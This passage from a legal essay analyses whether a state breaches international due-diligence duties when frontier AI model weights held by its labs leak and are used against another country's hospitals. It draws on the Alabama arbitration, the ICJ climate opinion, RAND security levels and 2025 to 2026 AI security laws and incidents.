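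State B would do better to argue that the phrase limits only the Commission's text, and that the customary duty is wider. The commentary gives this some support, because the Commission's reason for the limit has little to do with weights. The Commission wanted to keep the subject manageable and to exclude harm from monetary, socio-economic and similar policies, such as one country's interest rates hurting another country's exporters.

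Coco and de Souza Dias also cite a special rapporteur who told the Commission in 1983 that there had never been any intention to confine the subject to ecological questions. They add that in 2011 the Council of Europe relied on the duty to prevent harm when it recommended that its members take reasonable measures against significant cross-border disruption of the internet. They conclude that the duty covers digital harm generally, including non-physical harm. They think the Court referred to the environment in *Pulp Mills* simply because the case was environmental.

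This last point is fair, but it shows only that the Court left the question open. State B still has to show that states have accepted a wider duty as law. A recommendation by a regional body and a collection of government statements, many of them closer to the Corfu Channel duty, are weak support compared with the decades of practice on pollution.

State A can also argue that the wider duty would be too broad. Coco and de Souza Dias would extend it to harms such as substantial financial loss, reputational injury and political consequences. A government might then have to supervise every widely used program that a criminal could misuse abroad, which few governments would knowingly agree to do.

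State B should therefore make a much narrower claim. It could limit the claim to covered weights, which the home state's own law may already single out as dangerous, and to injuries that patients actually suffered. It would then be asking the court to treat one unusually hazardous activity like other hazardous activities, without asking it to rule on disinformation or stock market losses. This is still an argument by analogy, but a court could accept it without changing the law for all digital activities.

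There is also disagreement over when a state breaches the prevention duty. Coco and de Souza Dias argue that a state that fails to prevent the harm acts unlawfully only if it then refuses to compensate the victim. Their view resembles liability without a breach, which states have rarely accepted outside special treaties. The International Law Commission describes prevention as an obligation of conduct, and notes that a state that fails to fulfil it can incur state responsibility. The Commission's view is easier to reconcile with *Pulp Mills*, where the Court examined whether Uruguay's conduct had breached its obligations. It also suits State B better, since a government that let a lab ignore basic security would already be in breach before anyone claimed compensation.

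### The Commission's debate in 2026

The International Law Commission may eventually settle some of this. In May 2025 it decided to study due diligence as a separate topic and appointed Penelope Ridings as special rapporteur to lead the work and draft the reports. The Commission's guide to the project, *Due diligence in international law* (2026), lists her first report and describes the work as in progress. According to UNIDIR, that report acknowledges that the legal character of due diligence is unclear and proposes to identify elements common to general international law and its special fields, potentially including information technology.

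State B can invoke due diligence directly if it is an obligation in its own right. If it is only a standard of conduct, State B first has to find a duty to which the standard applies, which means arguing again from the cases about mines and fumes. *Due diligence as a secondary rule of general international law* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2021) notes that due diligence is usually seen as part of primary rules, then explores whether it could be a secondary rule instead. The Articles on State Responsibility contain no provision on due diligence.

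The Commission discussed Ridings's report in July 2026, and one member's speech shows why agreement will take time. In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, Oyarzábal (2026) warned that using environmental law as a template for other fields could distort the concept of due diligence, even though environmental law has produced the most detailed practice on it. Oyarzábal also recalled that the International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, had ended its own study of due diligence because it lacked a workable method.

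Oyarzábal suggested separating three ideas that courts have often conflated. The foundation would be a broad rule that states must not allow harmful activities within their jurisdiction or control. The prevention principle would apply that rule to the environment, with a threshold of significant harm and a requirement for impact assessments. Due diligence would be the standard for judging whether a state had complied.

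Under this scheme, State B could argue that the foundation covers harm to a hospital's computers as well as to a river. But the details that make the prevention duty workable, such as the harm threshold, would belong to environmental law, so State B would have less basis for saying what the broader duty requires.

Other parts of the speech are more helpful to State B's general approach. Oyarzábal observed that a strictly territorial idea of due diligence fits cyberspace poorly. He also noted that several states had argued in recent climate change proceedings before the International Court of Justice that due diligence extends beyond environmental harm. But both remarks come from one member early in a long project. Oyarzábal agreed with Ridings that it was too soon to decide whether due diligence is a primary or a secondary rule. Neither State A nor State B can yet cite a conclusion of the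 Commission on that question.

### The duty to protect life

Relying on human rights treaties avoids the argument about physical and digital harm. Besides refraining from unlawful killing, a state must take reasonable steps to protect people within its jurisdiction from criminals, companies and foreign governments. Coco and de Souza Dias explain that this duty includes having adequate laws and requiring businesses to take care themselves. It can be more demanding than the general duties, because a state may have to seek out information about threats instead of waiting for a warning.

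An attack that shuts down intensive care units threatens life whether the attackers use explosives or software. If State A knew that covered weights could make such attacks possible and did nothing about their security, it may well have failed to protect its own population.

The patients, however, are in State B. Under several human rights treaties, a state owes these duties only to people within its jurisdiction, which means people in its own territory and, in some circumstances, people abroad when it effectively controls them or the place they are in. State A controls neither the hospitals nor the patients. The European Court of Human Rights has been reluctant to find jurisdiction even where a state used force abroad without governmental control there. A duty to regulate a lab for the benefit of patients on another continent would go much further.

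Oyarzábal notes that some human rights bodies increasingly hold that states must regulate businesses to prevent violations abroad, and he mentions the Inter-American Court's expanded notion of effective control. State B's chances would therefore depend heavily on which treaties bind State A and which body hears the case. Under present case law, its chances before a European court would be poor. Whichever body hears the case, State B would be asking judges to extend to AI labs reasoning that is still contested for mines, factories and supply chains.

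### The precautionary argument

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, go further and argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI. They start from the risk that AI could cause human extinction. Its likelihood is unknown, but experts generally accept that it is not zero. Under the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures to prevent serious and irreversible harm. They combine this principle with the right to life and conclude that states must act now to reduce the risk.

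State B could adapt the argument by pointing out that a leak is also irreversible. A government that waits for proof that criminals can misuse a model may get that proof only after the weights have leaked.

The argument has several weak points, starting with the principle itself. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that its exact legal scope is still debated, so State B would have to win that dispute before turning to the other disputed points of law.

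Their argument is also easier in one respect because it concerns extinction, which would kill State A's own residents. State A would therefore have a duty to guard against it even if it owed nothing to people abroad. An attack on hospitals in State B need not kill anyone in State A. If State B relies on the right to life, it again faces the problem of jurisdiction, which precaution does not solve.

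State B may not need the precautionary principle, which matters most when nobody knows whether an activity is dangerous. If State A has officially classed the weights as dangerous, or its own evaluators have watched the model break into test networks, the risk is no longer speculative, and ordinary due diligence should be enough. The principle would be more useful for a new model that nobody has tested properly. Even then, it would require State A to take precautions without specifying which ones, such as guarded server rooms, fewer staff with access or a ban on publishing the weights.

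A more modest version treats precaution as part of due diligence. The Institute of International Law, a body of international lawyers, takes this approach in its resolution *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025). Under the resolution, due diligence includes appropriate precautionary measures wherever an activity may entail a risk of serious or irreversible harm. This reasoning would suit weights very well, but the resolution covers only the environment of the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace. State B could therefore borrow the reasoning but could not rely on the resolution as authority for applying it to weights.

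A treaty could avoid most of these difficulties, but existing treaties don't go far enough. Druzin and colleagues describe the Council of Europe's convention on AI, adopted in May 2024, as the first binding international treaty on the risks of AI. Its drafters deliberately kept its principles general, and it has no specific rule on securing weights.

State B would therefore probably plead the prevention duty first, because that duty can cover the years of weak regulation before the leak and does not require control over the victims. It could plead the other duties in the alternative.

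| Duty or argument | Best fit | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Corfu Channel duty | The gang runs the model on computers in State A, or State A knows of the theft and warns nobody | The gang attacks from State D, and some states doubt that the duty binds them in cyberspace |
| Prevention duty | State A leaves a lab with covered weights unregulated, and patients abroad suffer physical injury | The case law is environmental, and the Prevention Articles require harm to flow from the activity's physical quality |
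| Duty to protect life | The attack endangers people in State A, or State B can use a treaty body with a broad view of jurisdiction | State A does not control the hospitals or patients in State B |
| Precautionary argument | The model's dangers are still uncertain, but nobody could reverse a leak | The principle's legal contours are disputed, and it does not extend State A's jurisdiction to patients abroad |

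## What the state had to know and how much care it owed

A government cannot take precautions against a danger that nobody could have foreseen. State B therefore has to show what State A knew, or should have known, before the weights leaked. The same evidence helps determine how much care State A owed, because courts expect more of a government when the danger is grave and well known.

International courts and arbitrators developed these tests in cases about naval mines, warships, pollution and seabed mining. The tests are fairly well settled, but applying them to model weights requires arguing by analogy.

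### Proving what the government knew

State B may be able to prove *actual knowledge* with a document or a witness. For example, State A's evaluators may have reported that the model could break into hospital networks, or State B may have warned State A in writing that thieves were targeting the lab.

Without such evidence, a court may still infer from the circumstances that officials actually knew, as the International Court of Justice did in the Corfu Channel case. This inference will often be harder to draw for leaked weights than for the mines in that case, because governments watch their coasts but don't normally watch the traffic on a private company's network. State B would have a better chance of proving knowledge if one of State A's security agencies was monitoring the lab's network and logged an enormous transfer to an unknown address.

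State A may also have had *constructive knowledge*, meaning that it ought to have known. State B can establish this by showing that a reasonably attentive government would have discovered the danger, even if State A's officials were unaware of it.

| Duty | Knowledge required | What State A must have known about |
|---|---|---|
| Corfu Channel duty | Actual or inferred; some scholars would add constructive | A harmful use of its territory, such as the gang running the model on computers there |
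| Prevention duty | Actual, inferred or constructive | A risk that the weights would leak and cause significant harm abroad |
| Duty to protect life | Actual, inferred or constructive, and the state may have to look for threats | A threat to the lives of people within its jurisdiction |

The prevention duty is the easiest for State B to invoke, because it applies if State A knew or should have known of a risk, even if State A did not know about any particular thief or attack.

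In its 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice made it harder for states to plead ignorance (United Nations, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, 2025). The Court held that due diligence requires states to "actively pursue" the scientific information they need to assess the probability and seriousness of harm. It also agreed with an earlier tribunal that a state fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". States that lack the resources to obtain such information or act on it are excepted, but few countries with a frontier lab could rely on that exception.

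State A might object that its intelligence service knew about the threat but never told the regulator. This is unlikely to help, since both are organs of the same state. A private lab's knowledge, by contrast, is not automatically the government's. But if State A never required labs to report break-ins, State B can argue that the government chose not to find out.

A court would ask what State A could have known while it still had time to act, so an incident in November 2026 cannot show that a leak the previous March was foreseeable.

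### What governments could foresee by late 2026

In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cyber defence agency CISA issued a public warning about attempts to copy American models. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), they said that six China-based AI firms had extracted capabilities from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) quotes the agencies' description of the tactics as "aggressive, malicious, and targeted".

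The warning concerned distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers and uses them to train another model. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes it as an attack designed to capture a model's outputs and understand its reasoning. The attacker never gets the weights, which stay on the developer's servers.

If the United States were the home state, this warning would prove that its own agencies knew foreign firms were making a large effort to obtain the models' capabilities, but not that they expected anyone to steal the weights. Theft also requires different defences. A lab can limit distillation by checking who its customers are and how they use their accounts, but those checks do not stop an engineer from copying the weights to a portable drive.

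Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because of its offensive cyber capabilities, according to The Next Web. It gave about 40 companies access to strengthen their own security. On the day of the announcement, a handful of people in a private chat group reportedly gained access too. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where the model was located, using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup.

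The group reportedly used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks. Despite the word "leaked" in the headline, neither account mentions a copy of the weights. Anthropic said that it was investigating access through a contractor's systems and had no evidence that the access had reached its own core systems. David Lindner, a security executive at another company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that China must already have breached the model if a random online group could. He offered no evidence, so State B could not rely on this claim as proof of a theft. State B could make better use of his other point, that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, which made a breach "bound to happen".

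On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in a conference room. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October, and prosecutors charged the engineer with trying to intercept conversations. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it had "no indications" that the engineer improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. The published details of the complaint do not explain what the recordings were for or mention a foreign government. The case is therefore evidence of a possible insider threat, and no court has yet decided whether the charge is true.

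**Fireworks AI, October to November.** Fireworks runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two breaches. Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October and later attributed it to a financially motivated criminal group. In the second, on 24 October, intruders reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider.

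According to Claims Journal, Fireworks did not disclose until 9 November that the investigation of the first breach had found an impact on "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. The secrets were credentials that give people or programs access to a system. The intruders also reached billing records, but Fireworks did not store credit card numbers. It found no evidence that the intruders had obtained customers' prompts or the models' answers.

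Two Chinese-language reports specify that the exposed models included weights, but they translate "incomplete" differently. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) uses a word meaning that parts are missing, while *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) uses one meaning unfinished. The difference matters because a thief may be able to run a half-trained model but cannot run one with half its files missing. None of these reports identifies the models. Notion, one of the affected customers, used Fireworks to run open-weight models, which anyone can download.

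No confirmed theft of a closed frontier model's complete weights appears to have become public by early December 2026. State A could argue that labs were protecting their weights well enough, since intruders had repeatedly obtained less valuable material instead. But the owner may not notice a theft of weights, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none occurred. State B also does not need to show an earlier theft, because the prevention duty applies to risks that have not yet materialised.

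The incidents are most useful to State B as evidence of the routes a thief might take. The Mythos users came in through a contractor, and the second Fireworks intrusion came through a cloud provider. A government that wrote security rules for labs after these reports but ignored the labs' suppliers would overlook a route that intruders had already used twice. There is also evidence of demand. Greig reports that Google's researchers found criminal groups around the world hijacking companies' access to AI models and reselling it, which cost some victims more than $100,000 in a single day.

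Most of this information concerns American companies, and the September warning is evidence that the United States had actual knowledge. Even if another home state's agencies had received no such intelligence, the reports were public, and that state would struggle to explain why its own labs should be safer.

### The *Alabama* arbitration

The closest case to a private product escaping from its home state dates from the American Civil War, when private yards in neutral Britain built ships that became Confederate cruisers and attacked the US merchant fleet. One of them, the *Alabama*, reportedly captured 70 American vessels. In the 1871 Treaty of Washington, Britain and the United States agreed to send the dispute to five arbitrators in Geneva.

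The treaty required a neutral government to use "due diligence" to stop anyone in its jurisdiction from equipping a ship that the government had "reasonable ground to believe" was meant for war against a friendly state. Britain therefore could not escape responsibility just by showing that its ministers were uncertain about a ship's purpose.

*The Geneva Award in the "Alabama" Claims* (Adams, Sclopis, Stampfli and colleagues, 1872) describes how American diplomats warned the British government about the *Alabama* while it was under construction in Liverpool, known only as number 290. The government took no effective action in time, and its order to detain the ship came too late to be carried out. Two other vessels sent from Britain supplied the *Alabama* with its equipment and weapons near Terceira, in the Azores. Afterwards, British colonies repeatedly admitted it to their ports.

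All five arbitrators found that Britain had failed to use due diligence over the *Alabama*, including the British arbitrator, who gave separate reasons and refused to sign the award. The tribunal rejected the excuse that British law gave the government too little power to act. It voted four to one to order Britain to pay $15.5 million in gold for the damage done by the *Alabama* and other cruisers.

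Several of these facts resemble those of a leak. A private business made the product, which then left the country and became fully dangerous elsewhere. The *Alabama* took on its guns in the Azores, much as the gang in State D removes the model's safeguards after the weights have left State A. The ruling on legal powers also helps State B if no statute allowed State A's officials to inspect the lab.

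State A would emphasise the differences. The warnings about the *Alabama* concerned one identifiable ship in one port, whereas most public warnings about AI concern the whole industry. The ship also left as its builders and buyers intended, whereas a lab whose weights are stolen is itself a victim. The analogy is closer when the lab deliberately publishes the weights, especially if State A's evaluators have warned the government about that particular model.

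Like the *Trail Smelter* award, this one rests on an agreement. According to *The Treaty of Washington*, a history of the settlement, Britain denied that the treaty's rules had been international law during the war, but agreed that the arbitrators could apply them. State B should therefore rely on customary law for the duty itself and cite the award as an influential example of how to judge diligence.

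The arbitrators held that neutral governments had to exercise due diligence "in exact proportion to the risks" that their failure would create for either side in the war. Taken literally, this rule would be harsh, because the care required would depend only on the danger to the victim and not on what the neutral government could afford or achieve. Modern courts still require more care when the risk is greater, but they also weigh other factors.

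### What raises and lowers the standard

*Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011) is an advisory opinion by the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) on the duties of states that sponsor private companies mining the deep seabed.

The Chamber held that a sponsoring state must do its utmost to make the company follow the rules, but does not guarantee that the company will. It noted that treaties often use this kind of duty as a compromise, since it would be unreasonable to make a state pay for every violation by a private company and unsatisfactory to let it disclaim all private conduct.

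The Chamber called due diligence "a variable concept". Measures that were once sufficient may become inadequate as knowledge and technology improve, and riskier activities require more care. For example, the Chamber said that prospecting for minerals is generally less risky than exploring a deposit, and that exploring a deposit is less risky than exploiting it.

A court could draw a similar distinction for AI. A government might reasonably leave a small model to its developer, require guarded storage for covered weights, and insist on thorough testing before anyone publishes them. State A would answer that it never sponsored the lab, whereas a sponsoring state has formally agreed to vouch for a particular mining company. That difference weakens the opinion as authority for a duty to supervise AI labs, but not the Chamber's account of how diligence varies with risk, which the International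 Court of Justice drew on in 2025.

The Court's climate opinion gives the fullest list of factors. It starts with the probability and severity of the harm, which a court must consider together, so a small chance of a very grave attack can require as much care as a large chance of a moderate one. The severity of a leak depends on the model. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic used Mythos to find a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and that Mozilla used it to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. A criminal with the weights of such a model could look for similar flaws in hospital software and attack before anyone patched them.

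The Court held that the standard is more demanding when generally recognised *scientific information* shows that significant harm is highly probable, and that new knowledge can raise it further. State A therefore has to take more care if it tests a model and finds that it is dangerous. The duty to seek information removes most of the advantage a government could gain by not testing models.

The *available technology* limits how much care a state owes. States must use readily available technology to deal with a risk, and its cost may be crucial to what a court can reasonably expect of them. Restricting access to the weights and logging who copies them are ordinary measures. Stopping the best-equipped intelligence services may require protection that no lab has yet built. RAND's security levels help describe this gap. A court should not find State A at fault for failing to require protection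 that did not exist.

The Court also took account of international standards, including non-binding ones and recommended technical practices. No binding standard for securing weights applies worldwide, but a voluntary one could help a court decide what was reasonable. If State A had published security guidance for labs but never checked whether they followed it, State B could use that guidance against State A.

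Finally, the standard depends on the state's *capacity*. A country with a developed economy and effective institutions must do more than one without them, and the requirements rise as a country grows richer. The United Nations text of the opinion adds that limited means cannot justify undue delay or a general exemption. Limited capacity will seldom help the home state of a frontier lab. It could matter more for a small country that hosts a foreign lab's data centre and has few people able to inspect it. But that country chose to host the data centre, and State B could argue that the host should have refused covered weights until someone competent could check how the operator protected them.

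### Whether weights require a "stringent" standard

The Court went further for climate change and described the standard of due diligence as "stringent". Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, explains that this is an elevated standard. Under the Paris Agreement, for example, each state must do its utmost to ensure that its plan for reducing emissions reflects its highest possible ambition.

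What due diligence requires usually depends on each state's circumstances. The Court thought it could also set a general standard for climate change because science had established the danger beyond dispute, every state contributed to it and suffered from it, and action was urgent. In discussing the Paris Agreement, the Court also relied on the seriousness of the threat and on evidence that losses grow with every increment of warming.

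Irreversibility is not one of these reasons. The opinion discusses irreversible damage mainly under the precautionary principle, which would require State A to act before it had proof of danger but would not determine how strict its rules had to be.

State B can still argue indirectly that, because nobody can recall leaked weights, most of the effective precautions have to come before the leak. It can also argue that one failure can lead to many attacks by different groups, which makes the harm more severe and so increases the care that State A owed.

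This argument supports a demanding standard, but the comparison with climate change has two weaknesses. The evidence on AI misuse is newer and more contested than climate science. The risk of a leak is also less universal, since only a few countries have labs that hold frontier weights. State B could argue that this second difference helps its case, because a government with one or two such labs has far more influence over the danger than any single government has over the climate. But that is a reason to expect more of that particular government, whereas the Court was explaining why it could set a standard for all governments.

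An irreversible leak may leave copies in circulation forever, but the extra danger would be concentrated in the months before freely available models catch up. The harm to patients who die in those months is irreversible, but a court might hesitate to compare it with changes to the climate that last for centuries.

State B would probably persuade a court that the most capable covered weights require a high level of care. It is less likely to win a ruling that the "stringent" climate standard applies to AI in general, because advisory opinions are not binding and the Court tied its reasoning closely to climate science. The *Alabama* award may be the better authority. The arbitrators said that the circumstances called for "all possible solicitude" from the British government, and they based this on the facts of one dispute, without first finding a danger to every country.

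### Whether the test is too flexible to predict anything

State A could object that a standard with so many variables gives no guidance, because a judge could select among them to justify either result. Its officials had to choose security rules before the leak, but the court would judge those rules knowing that they had failed.

The International Court of Justice accepted that applying the standard "may be a complex operation", but said that the factors still provide guidance and that courts should apply them objectively. An objective test rules out a defence based only on the government's sincere belief that it had done enough, but it does not specify how much care is enough.

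The results of the *Alabama* arbitration are a better answer, because the tribunal applied the same rules to many ships and did not find against Britain every time. It held Britain responsible for the *Florida*, another ship built in Liverpool despite American warnings, and ruled that a Nassau court's decision to clear the ship did not relieve Britain of responsibility. The *Shenandoah* left London as a merchant vessel called the *Sea King* and became a warship only near Madeira. The arbitrators unanimously found that Britain had not lacked diligence in letting it leave. They also unanimously cleared Britain over five other cruisers, including the *Georgia* and the *Sumter*.

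The hardest question was whether the local authorities were negligent when the *Shenandoah* later stopped in Melbourne and secretly recruited more men. The tribunal found that they were, but only by three votes to two. The test was therefore fairly easy to apply when officials had ignored specific warnings or had no reason for suspicion, but the arbitrators disagreed about the case that fell between the two.

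A claim over leaked weights would probably follow the same pattern. If State A's agencies had warned that thieves were targeting a lab and the government still imposed no security requirements, State B would have a strong case. State A would have a strong defence if it had set sensible rules, inspected the lab and corrected the faults it found, but a foreign intelligence service had still stolen the weights by a previously unknown method.

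Under the factors, other things being equal, a state owes more care for a more dangerous model, and more after a public warning than before it. A government can use these comparisons to plan, even though it cannot calculate the exact minimum care it owes. The difficult cases will involve governments that required enough security to stop ordinary criminals but not a determined insider or a foreign intelligence service.

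## Judging the state's measures against theft, insiders and careless release

After deciding how much care State A owed, a court has to look at what State A actually did. No treaty or judgment explains how to do that for an AI lab, but earlier cases on due diligence suggest four questions:

1. Did State A have rules that required labs to protect covered weights?
2. Did those rules match the risk?
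3. Did it supervise the labs and enforce the rules?
4. Did it act on warnings?

In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice said that due diligence requires appropriate rules and some vigilance in enforcing them, against private companies as well as public bodies. Under the court's climate opinion, a state must take more care when the risk is greater. The *Alabama* tribunal faulted Britain for reacting too late to American warnings. Combining these points and applying them to model weights is an argument by analogy.

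*From Compute to Coercion*, a paper on hostile AI operations that fall short of the use of force, takes a similar approach to companies that rent out computing power. It proposes that states exercise due diligence by regulating these companies in proportion to the risk, the means reasonably available and their control over the infrastructure. It does not claim that the companies owe a general duty of due diligence under international law. If a lab keeps its weights in a rented data centre, State A's rules should therefore cover the data centre's operator as well as the lab.

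A shortcoming in one area does not necessarily make a state responsible. A government without an AI statute might still protect weights well enough through general computer-security law and frequent inspections. But strict rules do little to help State A's case if nobody enforces them or if its officials ignore a specific warning.

### RAND's five security levels

A court needs a way to compare levels of protection to decide whether the rules matched the risk. The usual scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for which the US research organisation RAND interviewed more than 30 experts. Each level describes the attackers that a lab could probably stop, and includes the protections of the levels below it.

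| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Access controls and standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights kept only on servers, with encryption and a check on copies |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and insiders | Tightly restricted access to weights and a programme against insider threats |
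| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-backed groups | Isolated storage, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network and supervised access for everyone |

SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a lab at that level. SL3 covers insiders but not the better intelligence services. A government that requires only SL3 therefore relies on its own counter-intelligence, or on luck, to keep those services from getting the weights.

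The scale measures security but does not determine how much a state must require. RAND describes its lists of protections as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

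State A could therefore find a reputable expert to testify that SL3 was enough. That testimony would be most persuasive if State A's officials had considered the question before the leak and recorded their reasons, and less so if its lawyers found the expert afterwards.

### How close labs are to SL5

In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible, and that labs would probably need help from national security agencies to achieve it. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from AI labs, has since been working on how to reach SL5. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026.

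The draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who can spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation. Its ten groups of controls range from access control to supply chains. It is meant to enable labs, by 2028 or 2029, to activate SL5 within six months of choosing to do so.

This first version focuses on things that take years to arrange, such as secure buildings and suitable chips. Covered models would sit in isolated enclaves on a network with no outside connection. A physical limit on outgoing data would keep the weights inside even if other protections failed. The limit could also make it impractical to train one model across several distant sites, which Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question. State A could cite this drawback in its defence, because the means reasonably available to a state depend partly on their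 effect on the industry.

Published estimates of labs' security are rough. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. The SL5 Task Force acknowledges in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice does not reach SL5.

AI Lab Watch, a site that criticises the companies' safety practices, reviewed the published policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It concluded that they planned only SL3 or SL4 for powerful models, and doubted that they would follow even those plans. A published policy is also weak evidence of actual security, and AI Lab Watch points out that a company has no simple way to demonstrate its security level to outsiders, even if it wants to. State A, however, can send inspectors, so it cannot easily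 plead ignorance of security inside its own labs.

SL3, at least, seems to be within a normal company's reach. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) applied RAND's scale to the techniques behind AI models. It concluded that a company could probably reach SL3 while keeping a recognisable corporate structure, but that SL4 and SL5 would require major sacrifices and perhaps government support. Techniques are harder to protect than weights because they exist in conversations, documents and people's memories, so a government would struggle to argue that SL3 for weights was too much to require of a frontier lab.

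### Which laws require protection

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for those models and their physical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), part of a voluntary code of practice, sets out one way to comply.

A company that signs the code chooses its own "Security Goal", which specifies the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover insiders, non-state outside attackers and any other attackers the company expects. The minimum is therefore close to SL3, and a company that expects interest from foreign intelligence services must go further.

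The code lists specific measures, including a register of every device and location that holds the weights, strong encryption, and a check at least every six months on who has access. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. It must explain its choices to the EU's AI Office, including how far they align with guidance such as RAND's. It must also report a serious security breach involving its model, such as the theft of the weights, normally within five days of learning of the model's involvement.

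These obligations exempt any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. This is sensible because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53, 2025) applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. These developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer.

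SB 53 requires a developer to publish a framework and comply with it, and the law provides for civil penalties. But it sets no minimum level of security, so a developer could publish a modest framework and follow it. The developer could also weaken the framework later, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The reporting rule has a large gap because theft of a frontier model's weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. In the worked example, the lab would not have to report the theft under that provision until someone in State B's hospitals was hurt.

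State B could cite the law's findings as evidence that legislators knew transparency alone was not enough. In them, the California legislature wrote that it intended to create more transparency, but that collective safety would depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to foreseeable risks.

*Other American states.* New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, broadly follows California's approach and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Illinois has gone further with a law signed on 6 July 2026, which, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, requires large developers to adopt safeguards to protect their weights from theft, tampering and unauthorised access. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it would not help the United States answer a claim about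 a leak in 2026.

In a claim against the United States, these state laws would count as American measures, for the same reason that a state regulator's failures would count as American omissions. EU law would not count as an American measure, even if an American lab followed the code to sell its model in Europe. The United States could point to the protection the lab actually had, but it could not claim to have required it.

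*US federal rules.* The executive order of June 2026 explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). Its voluntary framework is still unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that it was unclear which models the framework covered. An injured state could hardly credit the United States for security requirements that only participants in the process could read.

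Mills also reports that in June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain export licences for its Mythos and Fable models. Export controls make it unlawful to send weights abroad without permission, but they don't oblige a company to guard its servers, and a licensing requirement won't stop a foreign spy. Members of Congress introduced an American AI Security Act on 18 September, but State A cannot rely on a bill that has not become law.

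In late November, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argued that Washington must treat lab security as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision. This appeal suggests that companies were still making most of the important security choices.

China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to protect their systems under a graded scheme, which would cover a lab's servers. China also regulates generative AI services, but its published rules do not appear to set a level of protection for frontier weights. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a commentary on lab security, observes that most known frontier models from China are completely open. For those models, the question is whether the Chinese government should have allowed their release.

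| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it require protection of weights? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Act binding, code voluntary | Yes, but a company that signs the code chooses which attackers to guard against |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Indirectly: the company must follow its own published plan |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted | Broadly as in California |
| Illinois law | In force from 1 January 2027 | Yes |
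| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary framework | No general requirement for labs |
| US export controls | Binding where they apply | No, they restrict transfers abroad |
| Chinese law | General cybersecurity duties binding | Apparently not specifically |

None of these laws requires a particular RAND level. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, objects that AI developers write their own rules, whereas nuclear facilities have hazard categories with matching safeguards. It recommends that government agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each requires. Such a scale would make it easier for a court to judge whether State A's rules matched the risk.

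Most of the laws are also too new to have much of an enforcement record. California's Office of Emergency Services does not have to begin its annual public summaries of incidents until January 2027. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a study of how California is implementing SB 53, stresses that the state's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere. In Europe, the experts who chaired the drafting of the code praised the AI Office's technical staff but warned that there were too few, and supported a proposal to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people. If State A had an excellent statute but only a handful of inspectors, State B would ask how often they had inspected the lab.

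### Whether voluntary standards count against a state

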